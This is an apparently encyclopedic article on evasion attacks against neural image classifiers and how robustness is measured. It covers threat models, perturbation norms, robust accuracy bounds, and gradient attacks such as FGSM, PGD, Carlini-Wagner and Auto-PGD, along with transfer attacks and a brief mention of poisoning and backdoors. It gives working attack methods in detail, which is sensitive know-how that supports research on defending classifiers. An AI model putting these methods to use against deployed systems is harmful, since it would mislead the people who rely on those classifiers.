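# Evasion attacks on image classifiers and defence by adversarial training

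## Adversarial images and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands or millions of labelled pictures. An evasion attack deliberately alters an input to make a trained classifier return a wrong label. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Its true class is unchanged, and often a person sees no difference. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks are vulnerable to such attacks. The defence that has lasted best is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images. Much of the argument in the field is about measurement, because it is hard to tell whether a defended classifier resists attack or just hasn't been tested against the right attack.

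### What a classifier computes

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image as three such grids, for red, green and blue. Software usually divides these numbers by 255 before they enter the network, so they run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The classifier receives only this list, written x.

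The network passes x through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest probability (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. For example, if a three-class network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship", the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is "cat".

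Training uses a loss to measure how bad an answer is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the true class, and in this example it is 0.41. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number used in the calculation, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. Training uses the gradient for the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient for the pixel values to find which pixels to brighten and which to darken so that the loss rises. If the change moves the logits to 1.5 for "cat" and 1.6 for "dog", the loss roughly doubles to 0.85 and the label flips to "dog", although the two probabilities (0.43 and 0.47) are nearly equal.

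Most measurements in this field use four collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat and ship. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, with fewer examples of each. ImageNet, in the version most researchers use, has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

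### The discovery

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than the current generation of neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces them to theoretical work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that gradients can be used effectively to fool neural networks too.

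One group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, preprint posted in 2017), they trained a linear classifier on 100 MNIST images to tell 3s from 7s. They then altered a "3" in steps of ten grey levels, choosing each step to lower the classifier's score for the correct digit. The total change was limited to 5,000 grey levels, an average of about six for each of the 784 pixels. The classifier classified the result as a 7, though it looked only faintly like one. The digits were a toy example for an attack whose serious test was a detector of malicious PDF files, where adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier.

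The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), worked on large image networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label of their choice. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, labelled a random selection of photographs "ostrich" after changes averaging 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, which is less than two grey levels. They named such images adversarial examples and found one for every image they tried on every network they studied.

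In a test on MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Because a network can withstand heavy random noise and still fail against a tiny change chosen to mislead it, tests with random noise are a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

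### Evasion, poisoning and the choice of target

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker plants or relabels training images, or tampers with the model's parameters or the training code. Evasion happens at deployment, when the attacker controls only the model's input. Backdoor attacks need both stages, since the attacker first trains the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch, and later puts the trigger on an input. Guarding the training data does not prevent evasion, since Szegedy and colleagues fooled networks trained on ordinary data.

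These definitions come from the March 2025 edition. NIST (2026) released a public draft of its successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, on November 9, 2026, with comments open until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself, and adds an index for them.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses C(x) for the label the classifier gives x and y for the true class. An untargeted attack then needs an altered image x′ with C(x′) ≠ y, and a targeted attack needs C(x′) = y*, where y* is the class the attacker wants. *Wild Patterns* (2017) uses the terms "error-generic" and "error-specific" instead. Getting a stop sign classified as anything else is easier than getting it classified as a speed limit sign, and every successful targeted attack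 is also a successful untargeted one. Some targets are harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results separately for the easiest wrong class, the hardest and a random one. Robust accuracy normally counts any wrong label as a failure.

### Threat models and budgets

A claim that a classifier is robust can be tested only if it specifies the attacks it covers, because no classifier can withstand an attacker who may rewrite its weights or swap the photograph of a cat for one of a dog. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore ask every defence to come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a defence is either impossible or trivial to refute.

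An attack is either targeted or untargeted, depending on the attacker's goal. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and knows how the defence works. A black-box attacker can at most query the model and see its outputs, or attack a substitute model. There are many levels of knowledge in between. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a defender must assume that the attacker knows the defence method. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, provided that it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

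Robustness is normally measured in the white-box setting, where the attacker has the classifier's weights, although few real attackers do. This setting permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out in a review of how the field defines attackers. A classifier that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack within the same limits, but one that withstands every black-box attack may still fail against a white-box attack.

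Capability, for images, usually means a budget. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, and the size of δ may not exceed a limit ε. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1, or they would no longer make an image. "Size" can mean several things, and four measures, known as norms, are in common use. Take a perturbation that raises one value by 8 grey levels, lowers a second by 8, raises a third by 4 and leaves the rest alone:

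| Norm | What it measures | In grey levels | On the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 8 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length, √(8² + 8² + 4²) | 12 | 12/255 ≈ 0.047 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the changes, 8 + 8 + 4 | 20 | 20/255 ≈ 0.078 |
| ℓ0 | Number of changed values | 3 | 3 |

Conventions for ℓ0 differ slightly. Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels, so changing the red, green and blue values of a single pixel gives an ℓ0 distance of 1.

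The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image, each by up to 8 levels out of 255, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels each gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives a size of 1 in both norms, which is more than thirty times the usual ℓ∞ budget but well below the ℓ2 size of the faint change spread over the whole image. Robustness under one norm may therefore be little evidence of robustness under another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, states the general rule that attack success rates are meaningful only within a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly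 across threat models.

All four norms are proxies for the requirement that an adversarial example keep its true class. It is safe to assume that perturbations meet this requirement when ε is small, but not when ε is large. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker could turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier could then do better than guess. Real attackers also don't confine themselves to small changes. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a highly limited model of real threats, but defend them by arguing that a classifier that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. This argument is convincing when the real attacker can also make small changes, for instance by uploading an image file, but weaker when the attacker can only put a sticker on a road sign and cannot control single pixel values.

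### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a specified attack and budget. If a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and an attack within the budget then makes it mislabel 4,000 of those, clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 50%. The attack's success rate, which here counts only the images labelled correctly before the attack, is 44% and is easy to confuse with robust accuracy.

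A defender would like to know the true robust accuracy, the share of test images for which C(x + δ) = y for every δ within the budget. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, each value can take up to 17 whole grey levels, so a single image can have around 10^3780 permitted variants, far too many to test. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails on one input in a billion has less than a 0.1% chance of failing even once in a million random trials. An attack searches far more effectively than random sampling, but it still tests only a minute part of the space.

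If an attack finds a perturbation that works, the classifier is not robust on that image, but if the attack fails, such a perturbation may still exist. Robust accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Adding another attack, and counting an image as lost if either one succeeds, can lower the measured accuracy but cannot raise it.

Biggio and colleagues ran into the problem at the very start. Their plain gradient attack had little success against neural networks in the PDF test, so the networks seemed much more robust than the other classifiers. This result reflected a weakness in the attack, because the networks' scores were almost flat over large regions, which left the gradient close to zero and stalled the attack after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that drew each malicious file towards known legitimate ones, the attack got past the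 networks much more often.

The same caution applies to two other measures that Carlini and colleagues describe. One is the worst-case loss, the average over test images of

max L(f(x + δ), y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the network and L the loss. An attack may miss the maximum, and then it makes the worst case look milder than it is. The other measure drops the fixed budget and asks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Here an attack can only overestimate the distance, since a shorter route may exist.

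A lower bound on robust accuracy requires certificates. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer on a given image. According to Carlini and Wagner, proofs are sound but much harder to carry out, while attacks are practical but reveal little if they are weak. Like a failed attack, a failed proof is inconclusive, because the image may be robust for reasons that the method of proof cannot capture. The share of images that are both correctly labelled and certified is thus a lower bound. If 3,500 of the 10,000 images in the example are correctly labelled and certified, and 5,000 survive the attack, the true robust accuracy lies between 35% and 50%. The other 1,500 images that survive the attack have no certificate, so their robustness is unknown. A better attack or a better proof would reduce that number.

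## Attacks that use the model's gradients

Nearly all white-box attacks on images follow the gradient with respect to the pixel values, but they differ in how far they move each value, how often they recompute the gradient and when they stop. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of published attacks, sorts them into two families. Fixed-budget attacks look for the most damaging perturbation within a given ε, and so measure robust accuracy at that ε. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label, and the sizes of these perturbations give an estimate of robust accuracy at every ε.

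### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest fixed-budget attack comes from thinking about a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·x + b.

A perturbation δ changes this score by w·δ. If no input value may change by more than ε, the score rises most when each value changes by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so δ = ε · sign(w). The score then rises by ε · m · n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average absolute weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) concluded in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many tiny changes can add up to one large change in the output.

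For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and the usual budget of 8/255, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. This would wipe out nearly all of the one-logit lead that "cat" had over "dog" in the earlier example of the cat photograph. If each sign is instead chosen by coin toss, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is ε · √(Σwᵢ²), or about 0.017 if every weight has magnitude 0.01. Changes with the chosen signs are thus √3,072, or about 55, times as effective as random changes of the same size. The ratio grows with the size of the image, reaching 388 at 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet. This helps explain the gap that Szegedy and colleagues found between random noise and adversarial changes.

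A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss may be close to linear. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore put the gradient of the loss in the place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient computation per image, whereas the earlier search by Szegedy and colleagues needed a long optimisation for each one. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so moving one value less would not allow another to move further.

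For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell MNIST 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the rate to 99%. That budget is large, but the digits remain readable because MNIST images are almost purely black and white. Against a neural network trained on all ten digits, the same attack caused errors on 89.4% of images, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

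### Many small steps

The gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computes it. If the loss surface bends within the budget, one big step can go in a direction that was right at the start and is wrong by the end. This is why about one image in ten survived FGSM in the test on MNIST, although ε was large. The basic iterative method, by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, give it as

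x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))),

where α is the step size and "clip" moves any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues aimed at the class that the network considered least likely, so that a success would be a drastic error and not a confusion of two similar breeds of dog.

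The basic iterative method always starts from the original image, so repeating it brings nothing new. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can run it several times and keep the best result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))),

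where Π, the projection, returns the nearest permitted image. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) For an ℓ∞ budget, projection is simply clipping. For an ℓ2 budget, PGD steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it has become longer.

For example, a red value might be 120, with a budget of 8 grey levels and a step of 2. If the run starts from the original image and the gradient for this value stays positive, the first four steps take it to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth would take it to 130, which is outside the budget, so projection returns it to 128. It stays there while the other 3,071 values continue to change. If those changes make its gradient negative, the next step takes it back to 126.

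From this starting point the value can only be one of nine numbers: 112, 114 and so on up to 128. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that runs with a fixed step often get caught in a loop on the edge of the budget, for example jumping back and forth between the same two images. Once PGD returns to an image it has already visited, it must repeat the same steps, because the rule for each step doesn't depend on earlier ones. They attacked twelve adversarially trained models with up to 1,000 steps per image and stopped a run as soon as it repeated itself. This saved about 90% to 96% of the steps on eight of the models and didn't change the measured robust accuracy of any of the twelve. Most successful attacks needed very few steps, with a median of two or three on every model, but a few images take hundreds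 or thousands.

### The smallest change that works

Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t was a minimum-norm attack. An optimiser cannot use the label as a condition directly, because it jumps from one class to another and has no gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised a sum of two terms,

c · ‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

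The loss is computed for the target class t, so it is low when the network favours t. The constant c sets the weight on the size of the change, and the method searches over c for the closest image that the network classifies as t. The optimiser, box-constrained L-BFGS, is a general-purpose method that also estimates the function's curvature and keeps each variable within set limits. It needs so much computation that it was hard to use for training, which was one reason for inventing FGSM.

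DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, needs neither the constant nor the general-purpose optimiser. For a linear classifier with two classes, in which the sign of f(x) = w·x + b decides the label, the shortest path to the boundary runs at right angles to it:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

In the linear example above, moving an image with a score of 0.96 to the decision boundary would require a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74. Because the weights all have the same magnitude, FGSM makes the same perturbation, changing every value by 8 grey levels. With unequal weights the two attacks differ, because DeepFool changes the heavily weighted values more. For a neural network, DeepFool uses the gradient of f in place of w, and recomputes it after each step until the label changes. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepFool's perturbations are smaller than those of FGSM at a similar success rate. However,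 DeepFool accepts any wrong label and stops soon after it crosses a boundary, and the point where it crosses may not be the nearest one.

Carlini and Wagner went back to the sum of two terms and improved each part of it. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(largest other logit − logit of t, −κ).

The term g is positive as long as some other class scores higher than the target. Once the target leads by κ, g stops falling, and the optimiser can improve the objective only by making δ smaller. With κ = 0 the target only has to score highest, while a larger κ requires a more confident mistake. The attack keeps pixel values valid by writing the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image and the search needs no bounds. A binary search finds the smallest c that still produces the target label.

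Carlini and Wagner chose the loss g by experiment, comparing seven candidates on 1,000 MNIST cases with random target classes. Cross-entropy always succeeded but needed an average ℓ2 change of 4.35, against 3.47 for the logit difference. Three other losses, all computed from probabilities, succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases. Cross-entropy needed larger changes because no single value of c, the constant that weights the loss against distance, suited the whole search. The gradient of the loss averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one, which is about 500,000 times larger. A c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later on, when the optimiser did little to keep the distance small.

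This precision requires a lot of computation. The comparison used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target. A stored image can hold only whole grey levels, so rounding can undo a perturbation that barely succeeds. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images and, where rounding had made the attack fail, repaired them by changing one value at a time.

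FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary, is a later minimum-norm attack by Croce and Hein that needs less computation. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary as flat at each step, but it also pulls the search back towards the original image to keep the change small. Checking the boundary with every other class takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so Croce and Hein also made a version that considers one target class at a time. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper on the trade-off between robustness and the ability to tell classes apart, left FAB out of its tests, describing it as much less effective than the alternatives.

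Sparse attacks, which limit the number of changed pixels, need a different approach because a count has no useful gradient. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, by Papernot and colleagues, uses the gradients of the logits to find the pair of pixels that most raises the target class's score while lowering the others. It changes that pair and repeats the process until the label changes or it reaches the limit on changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner instead start by letting their ℓ2 attack change any pixel in the image. They then restore and freeze the pixels that contribute least, and repeat with the rest until the attack fails. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises tests of 102 attack implementations on nine networks and lists σ-zero, a newer ℓ0 attack, among the four best methods.

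### The choice of loss

Fixed-budget attacks have trouble with cross-entropy too. Write z for the logits and p for the probabilities. The gradient of cross-entropy is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ, with the sum over all wrong classes i.

When the network is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so every term almost vanishes. In the cat example, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the factor p_y − 1 is −0.33. Multiplying all the logits by 10 shrinks it to −0.00005, and multiplying them by 100 makes it so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. The label is "cat" in all three cases, and the scaling makes no image harder to attack, but PGD has no direction to follow once the gradient rounds to zero.

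Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the model's logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. The model had 81.3% accuracy on clean images, and a gradient attack with cross-entropy loss reduced this only to 79.7%. With a better loss, the attack reduced it to 41.2%.

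One remedy is the margin that Carlini and Wagner used, which for an untargeted attack is

CW = (largest wrong logit) − z_y.

It is positive exactly when the label is wrong, and its gradient does not fade as the network grows more confident. But its size still depends on the scale of the logits: in the cat example it is −1, and −10 after multiplication by 10. A defence with extreme logits could therefore still cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein divide the margin by another difference of logits:

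DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. This is the difference-of-logits ratio. For the cat it is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 however one rescales the logits. Adding a constant to all of them makes no difference either. Per model, the margin loss gave robust accuracies up to 21 points worse for the attacker than the ratio, and never more than 5 points better.

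### Auto-PGD

PGD also requires the user to choose a step size, and a poor choice makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein add that the loss soon levels off whatever the step size, so running a thousand steps does not guarantee a strong attack. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs, and the user sets only the number of steps. It starts with large steps to explore the permitted region and ends with small ones to refine the best point found.

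1. The first step size is 2ε. With a budget of 8 grey levels this is 16 levels, the full width of the permitted range.
2. Each later step has momentum. The algorithm computes an ordinary PGD step, goes 75% of the way, and adds 25% of its previous movement. Suppose the value of 120 has jumped to 128 in the first step and its gradient then turns negative. Plain PGD with this step size would throw it to 112. Auto-PGD moves it by 0.75 × (−16) + 0.25 × 8 = −10, to 118.
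3. At fixed checkpoints the algorithm reviews its progress. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the reviews become more frequent towards the end.
4. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves it if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at the last checkpoint. This second rule breaks loops.
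5. After each halving, the search restarts from the image with the highest loss so far.

After three halvings the step is down to 2 levels, the fixed step in the PGD example.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with three step sizes, on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. All the attacks had the same number of steps. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, on 37 with the margin loss and on 35 with the ratio. It lost mainly on models with misleading gradients, where a constant step of 2ε happened to work best. The table gives the average robust accuracy over the 43 models, and lower figures mean a stronger attack.

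| Attack | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner margin | Difference-of-logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single version of PGD (momentum, step ε/4) | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The new step rule lowers the average by one or two points, and replacing the cross-entropy loss lowers it by four or five, so most of the improvement over standard PGD came from changing the loss. Auto-PGD has a small advantage, and it needs no tuning.

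Doldo and colleagues dispute even the small advantage. In their tests, plain PGD beat Auto-PGD on five of seven CIFAR models, on four of them by seven points or more. But the accuracy they report under Auto-PGD looks too high. They found that one widely used CIFAR-10 model still classified 69.35% of images correctly when Auto-PGD ran with 500 steps and five restarts. Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% on the same model and perturbation budget with 100 steps and no restarts, and a longer run should not do worse. A fault in the set-up is more likely than a real weakness in Auto-PGD, and such faults are common. Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks tested, and Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such discrepancies to details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A robustness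 figure therefore depends on the implementation of an attack as well as the choice of attack.

### Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

A first-order attack uses gradients but not curvature. Mądry and colleagues suggested that PGD is, for practical purposes, the strongest first-order attack. If so, a classifier that withstands PGD would also withstand the others, and training against PGD would be enough to defend against them all.

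Mądry and colleagues took five example images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. For each image and network, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the budget until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for a given image and network were close together, with no outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as two random points in the permitted region. The loss therefore had many separate local maxima of nearly the same value. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other gradient attacks would not find a much higher maximum either, though they conceded that isolated ones might exist.

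The experiment shows that PGD on cross-entropy reliably reaches a typical peak of cross-entropy, which is a narrower claim than the one it became known for. An attacker wants the model to output a wrong label, and the highest cross-entropy that PGD finds is an imperfect guide to whether that is possible. In August 2026, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* compared two adversarially trained models whose average losses after 20 steps of PGD differed by only 0.052. Their robust accuracies differed by more than this would suggest.

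Croce and Hein re-tested the models that Mądry and colleagues had trained and found adversarial examples that PGD had missed. The CIFAR-10 model had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered this to 44.75%, and a version that used the ratio loss and tried nine target classes in turn lowered it to 44.28%. Both are first-order attacks, so PGD as originally run was not the strongest attack of this kind, though its figure was only about three points higher. On the MNIST model, both versions of Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy to 90.57%, while Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores and no gradients, lowered it to 88.56% by finding adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed.

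Much larger failures occur when the gradients are useless. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on voting systems that use machine learning, tried an ℓ∞ budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image entirely. Any working attack must then reduce robust accuracy to zero. Against one type of network, PGD and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy both failed to reach zero, and a related attack with momentum left robust accuracy at 16% on one of the test sets. Random restarts can't be relied on to fix this, however many are used, because the loss gives the attack no direction to follow.

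The original claim that PGD with random restarts approximates the strongest first-order attacker is still accepted by convention, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* cited it in November 2026. The claim holds roughly for adversarially trained models with well-behaved gradients, but it is not safe to assume for a new kind of defence.

### Attacks that beat Auto-PGD

The clearest improvement since 2020 again comes mainly from the loss. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, a paper they revised in March 2025, take the difference between two probabilities instead of two logits:

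PM = (largest wrong probability) − p_y.

The Probability Margin Attack uses a loss based on the difference between the probabilities of the true class and the strongest wrong class. The gradient of this loss is a weighted mixture of two others, one that pushes the image away from the true class and one that pulls it towards the strongest wrong class. For the first 25 of its 100 steps, the attack uses only one of the two probabilities, to find a good starting point. It uses the difference for the other 75. The step size starts at 2ε and shrinks along a cosine curve.

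They tested the new attack on 29 of the most robust models on a public leaderboard, and it beat untargeted Auto-PGD on every one, whichever loss Auto-PGD used. For example, Auto-PGD reduced an ImageNet model's accuracy from 78.2% to 59.3% with cross-entropy and 59.7% with the ratio, while the new attack reduced it to 57.4%. On the ten CIFAR-10 models, the new attack took about 3% of the running time of AutoAttack, the standard suite of four attacks, and did better on two models and tied on a third. Combined with targeted Auto-PGD, it beat AutoAttack on all 29 models, by at most 0.15 points.

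Because the new loss uses probabilities, its gradient still vanishes when the network is almost certain of the true class. The leaderboard models are adversarially trained and rarely that confident, so these tests give little evidence of how well Xie and colleagues' attack would work against a defence with inflated logits.

Choosing better target classes can also strengthen an attack. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, but the wrong class with the highest logit may not be the easiest to reach. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents an attack that chooses targets by assuming the network is almost linear at the scale of typical perturbations, then runs Auto-PGD with those targets. The attack beat AutoAttack on several robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models and was more than five times as fast.

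These gains are small compared with those of earlier years. When Xie and colleagues ran 17 attacks together on the ten CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy was less than 0.2 points below the AutoAttack figure on nine models and 0.99 points below it on the tenth. Gradient attacks seem to find nearly as many adversarial examples as they can on adversarially trained models of this kind, but these results do not show how many all the attacks miss. Auto-PGD also remains the standard attack in practice. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) used it, as part of AutoAttack, to test a defence based on a new learning method.

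### Random classifiers and universal perturbations

Some defences add randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount or adding noise before classifying it. The gradient then differs from one run to the next, so a step that helps against one random draw may not help against another. Athalye and colleagues address this with expectation over transformation, in which the attacker maximises the average loss over the random draws. The attacker estimates the gradient of that average by computing several gradients at the same image and averaging them. Croce and Hein average 20, so each step takes about 20 times as much computation. With this change, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy was the strongest of their attacks on randomised classifiers, closely followed by Auto-PGD on the ratio. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the boundary that the image can be classified correctly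 again on the next random draw.

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single perturbation can work on most images. Their algorithm goes through a small sample of images. Whenever the current perturbation fails on an image, the algorithm computes the small extra change needed to push that image over the boundary, much as DeepFool does, and adds this change to the perturbation. The resulting universal perturbation also works on images outside the sample and, as Zhang and colleagues note, on other networks. The attacker needs gradients only to compute the perturbation, and can then add it to any image without further computation.

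## Attacks that see only the model's answers

A black-box attacker has no access to the target's gradients. Transfer attacks instead compute the perturbation on a different model. Query attacks send altered images to the target and use its answers to decide what to change next. They progress faster when the target returns class probabilities than when it returns only a label.

### Borrowing another model's gradients

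A transfer attack needs a substitute, a model that does the same task as the target and whose weights the attacker has. For ImageNet, the attacker can use a published network. Papernot and colleagues developed a way to train a substitute when the target has no public equivalent. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attacker collects a few images, such as ten of each digit, and has the target label them. The attacker trains a substitute on these labels, uses its gradients to create new images that reveal more of the target's decision boundaries, has the target label those as well, and repeats. The substitute's architecture has little effect on success. However, the method needs a great many queries on a large dataset, and later work on ImageNet mostly uses ready-made networks.

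Iterative attacks do best on a known model but transfer poorly to others. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) computed perturbations on the ImageNet network Inception-v3 with ε = 16/255 and tested them on the related Inception-v4. A single FGSM step fooled Inception-v3 on 72.3% of images and Inception-v4 on 28.2%. Ten steps of the basic iterative method fooled Inception-v3 every time, but Inception-v4 on only 22.8% of images. The iterative search apparently settled on peaks of the loss that exist only in Inception-v3, much as a model can overfit its training data.

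Their remedy is to let each step depend on all the gradients so far:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓL(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₖ, y)‖₁
xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)).

Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm puts them all on the same scale. The factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient to keep at each step, and μ = 1, which simply adds up the normalised gradients, worked best. Suppose the normalised gradients for one pixel value are 3, 2 and −1 in some small unit. The basic method would lower the value at the third step, but with momentum the sum is still 4, so the value keeps rising. Momentum raised the success rate on Inception-v4 to 48.8% without lowering it on Inception-v3. Dong and colleagues think the steadier direction carries the search past peaks specific to one model. Another possible explanation they mention is that steadier steps produce a perturbation with a larger ℓ2 norm inside the same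 ℓ∞ budget.

Input diversity tackles the same overfitting by altering the image before each gradient computation. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, use

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(T(xₖ), y))),

where T leaves the image alone half the time. Otherwise it enlarges the image from 299 pixels across to a random size below 330 and pads it with zeros to 330. The perturbation then has to work at many sizes and positions. Unlike expectation over transformation, the method takes one random draw per step and doesn't average. In their own test from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, with a budget of 15 grey levels, the basic method succeeded on 14.8% of images, input diversity on 35.5%, momentum on 36.6%, and the two together on 63.9%.

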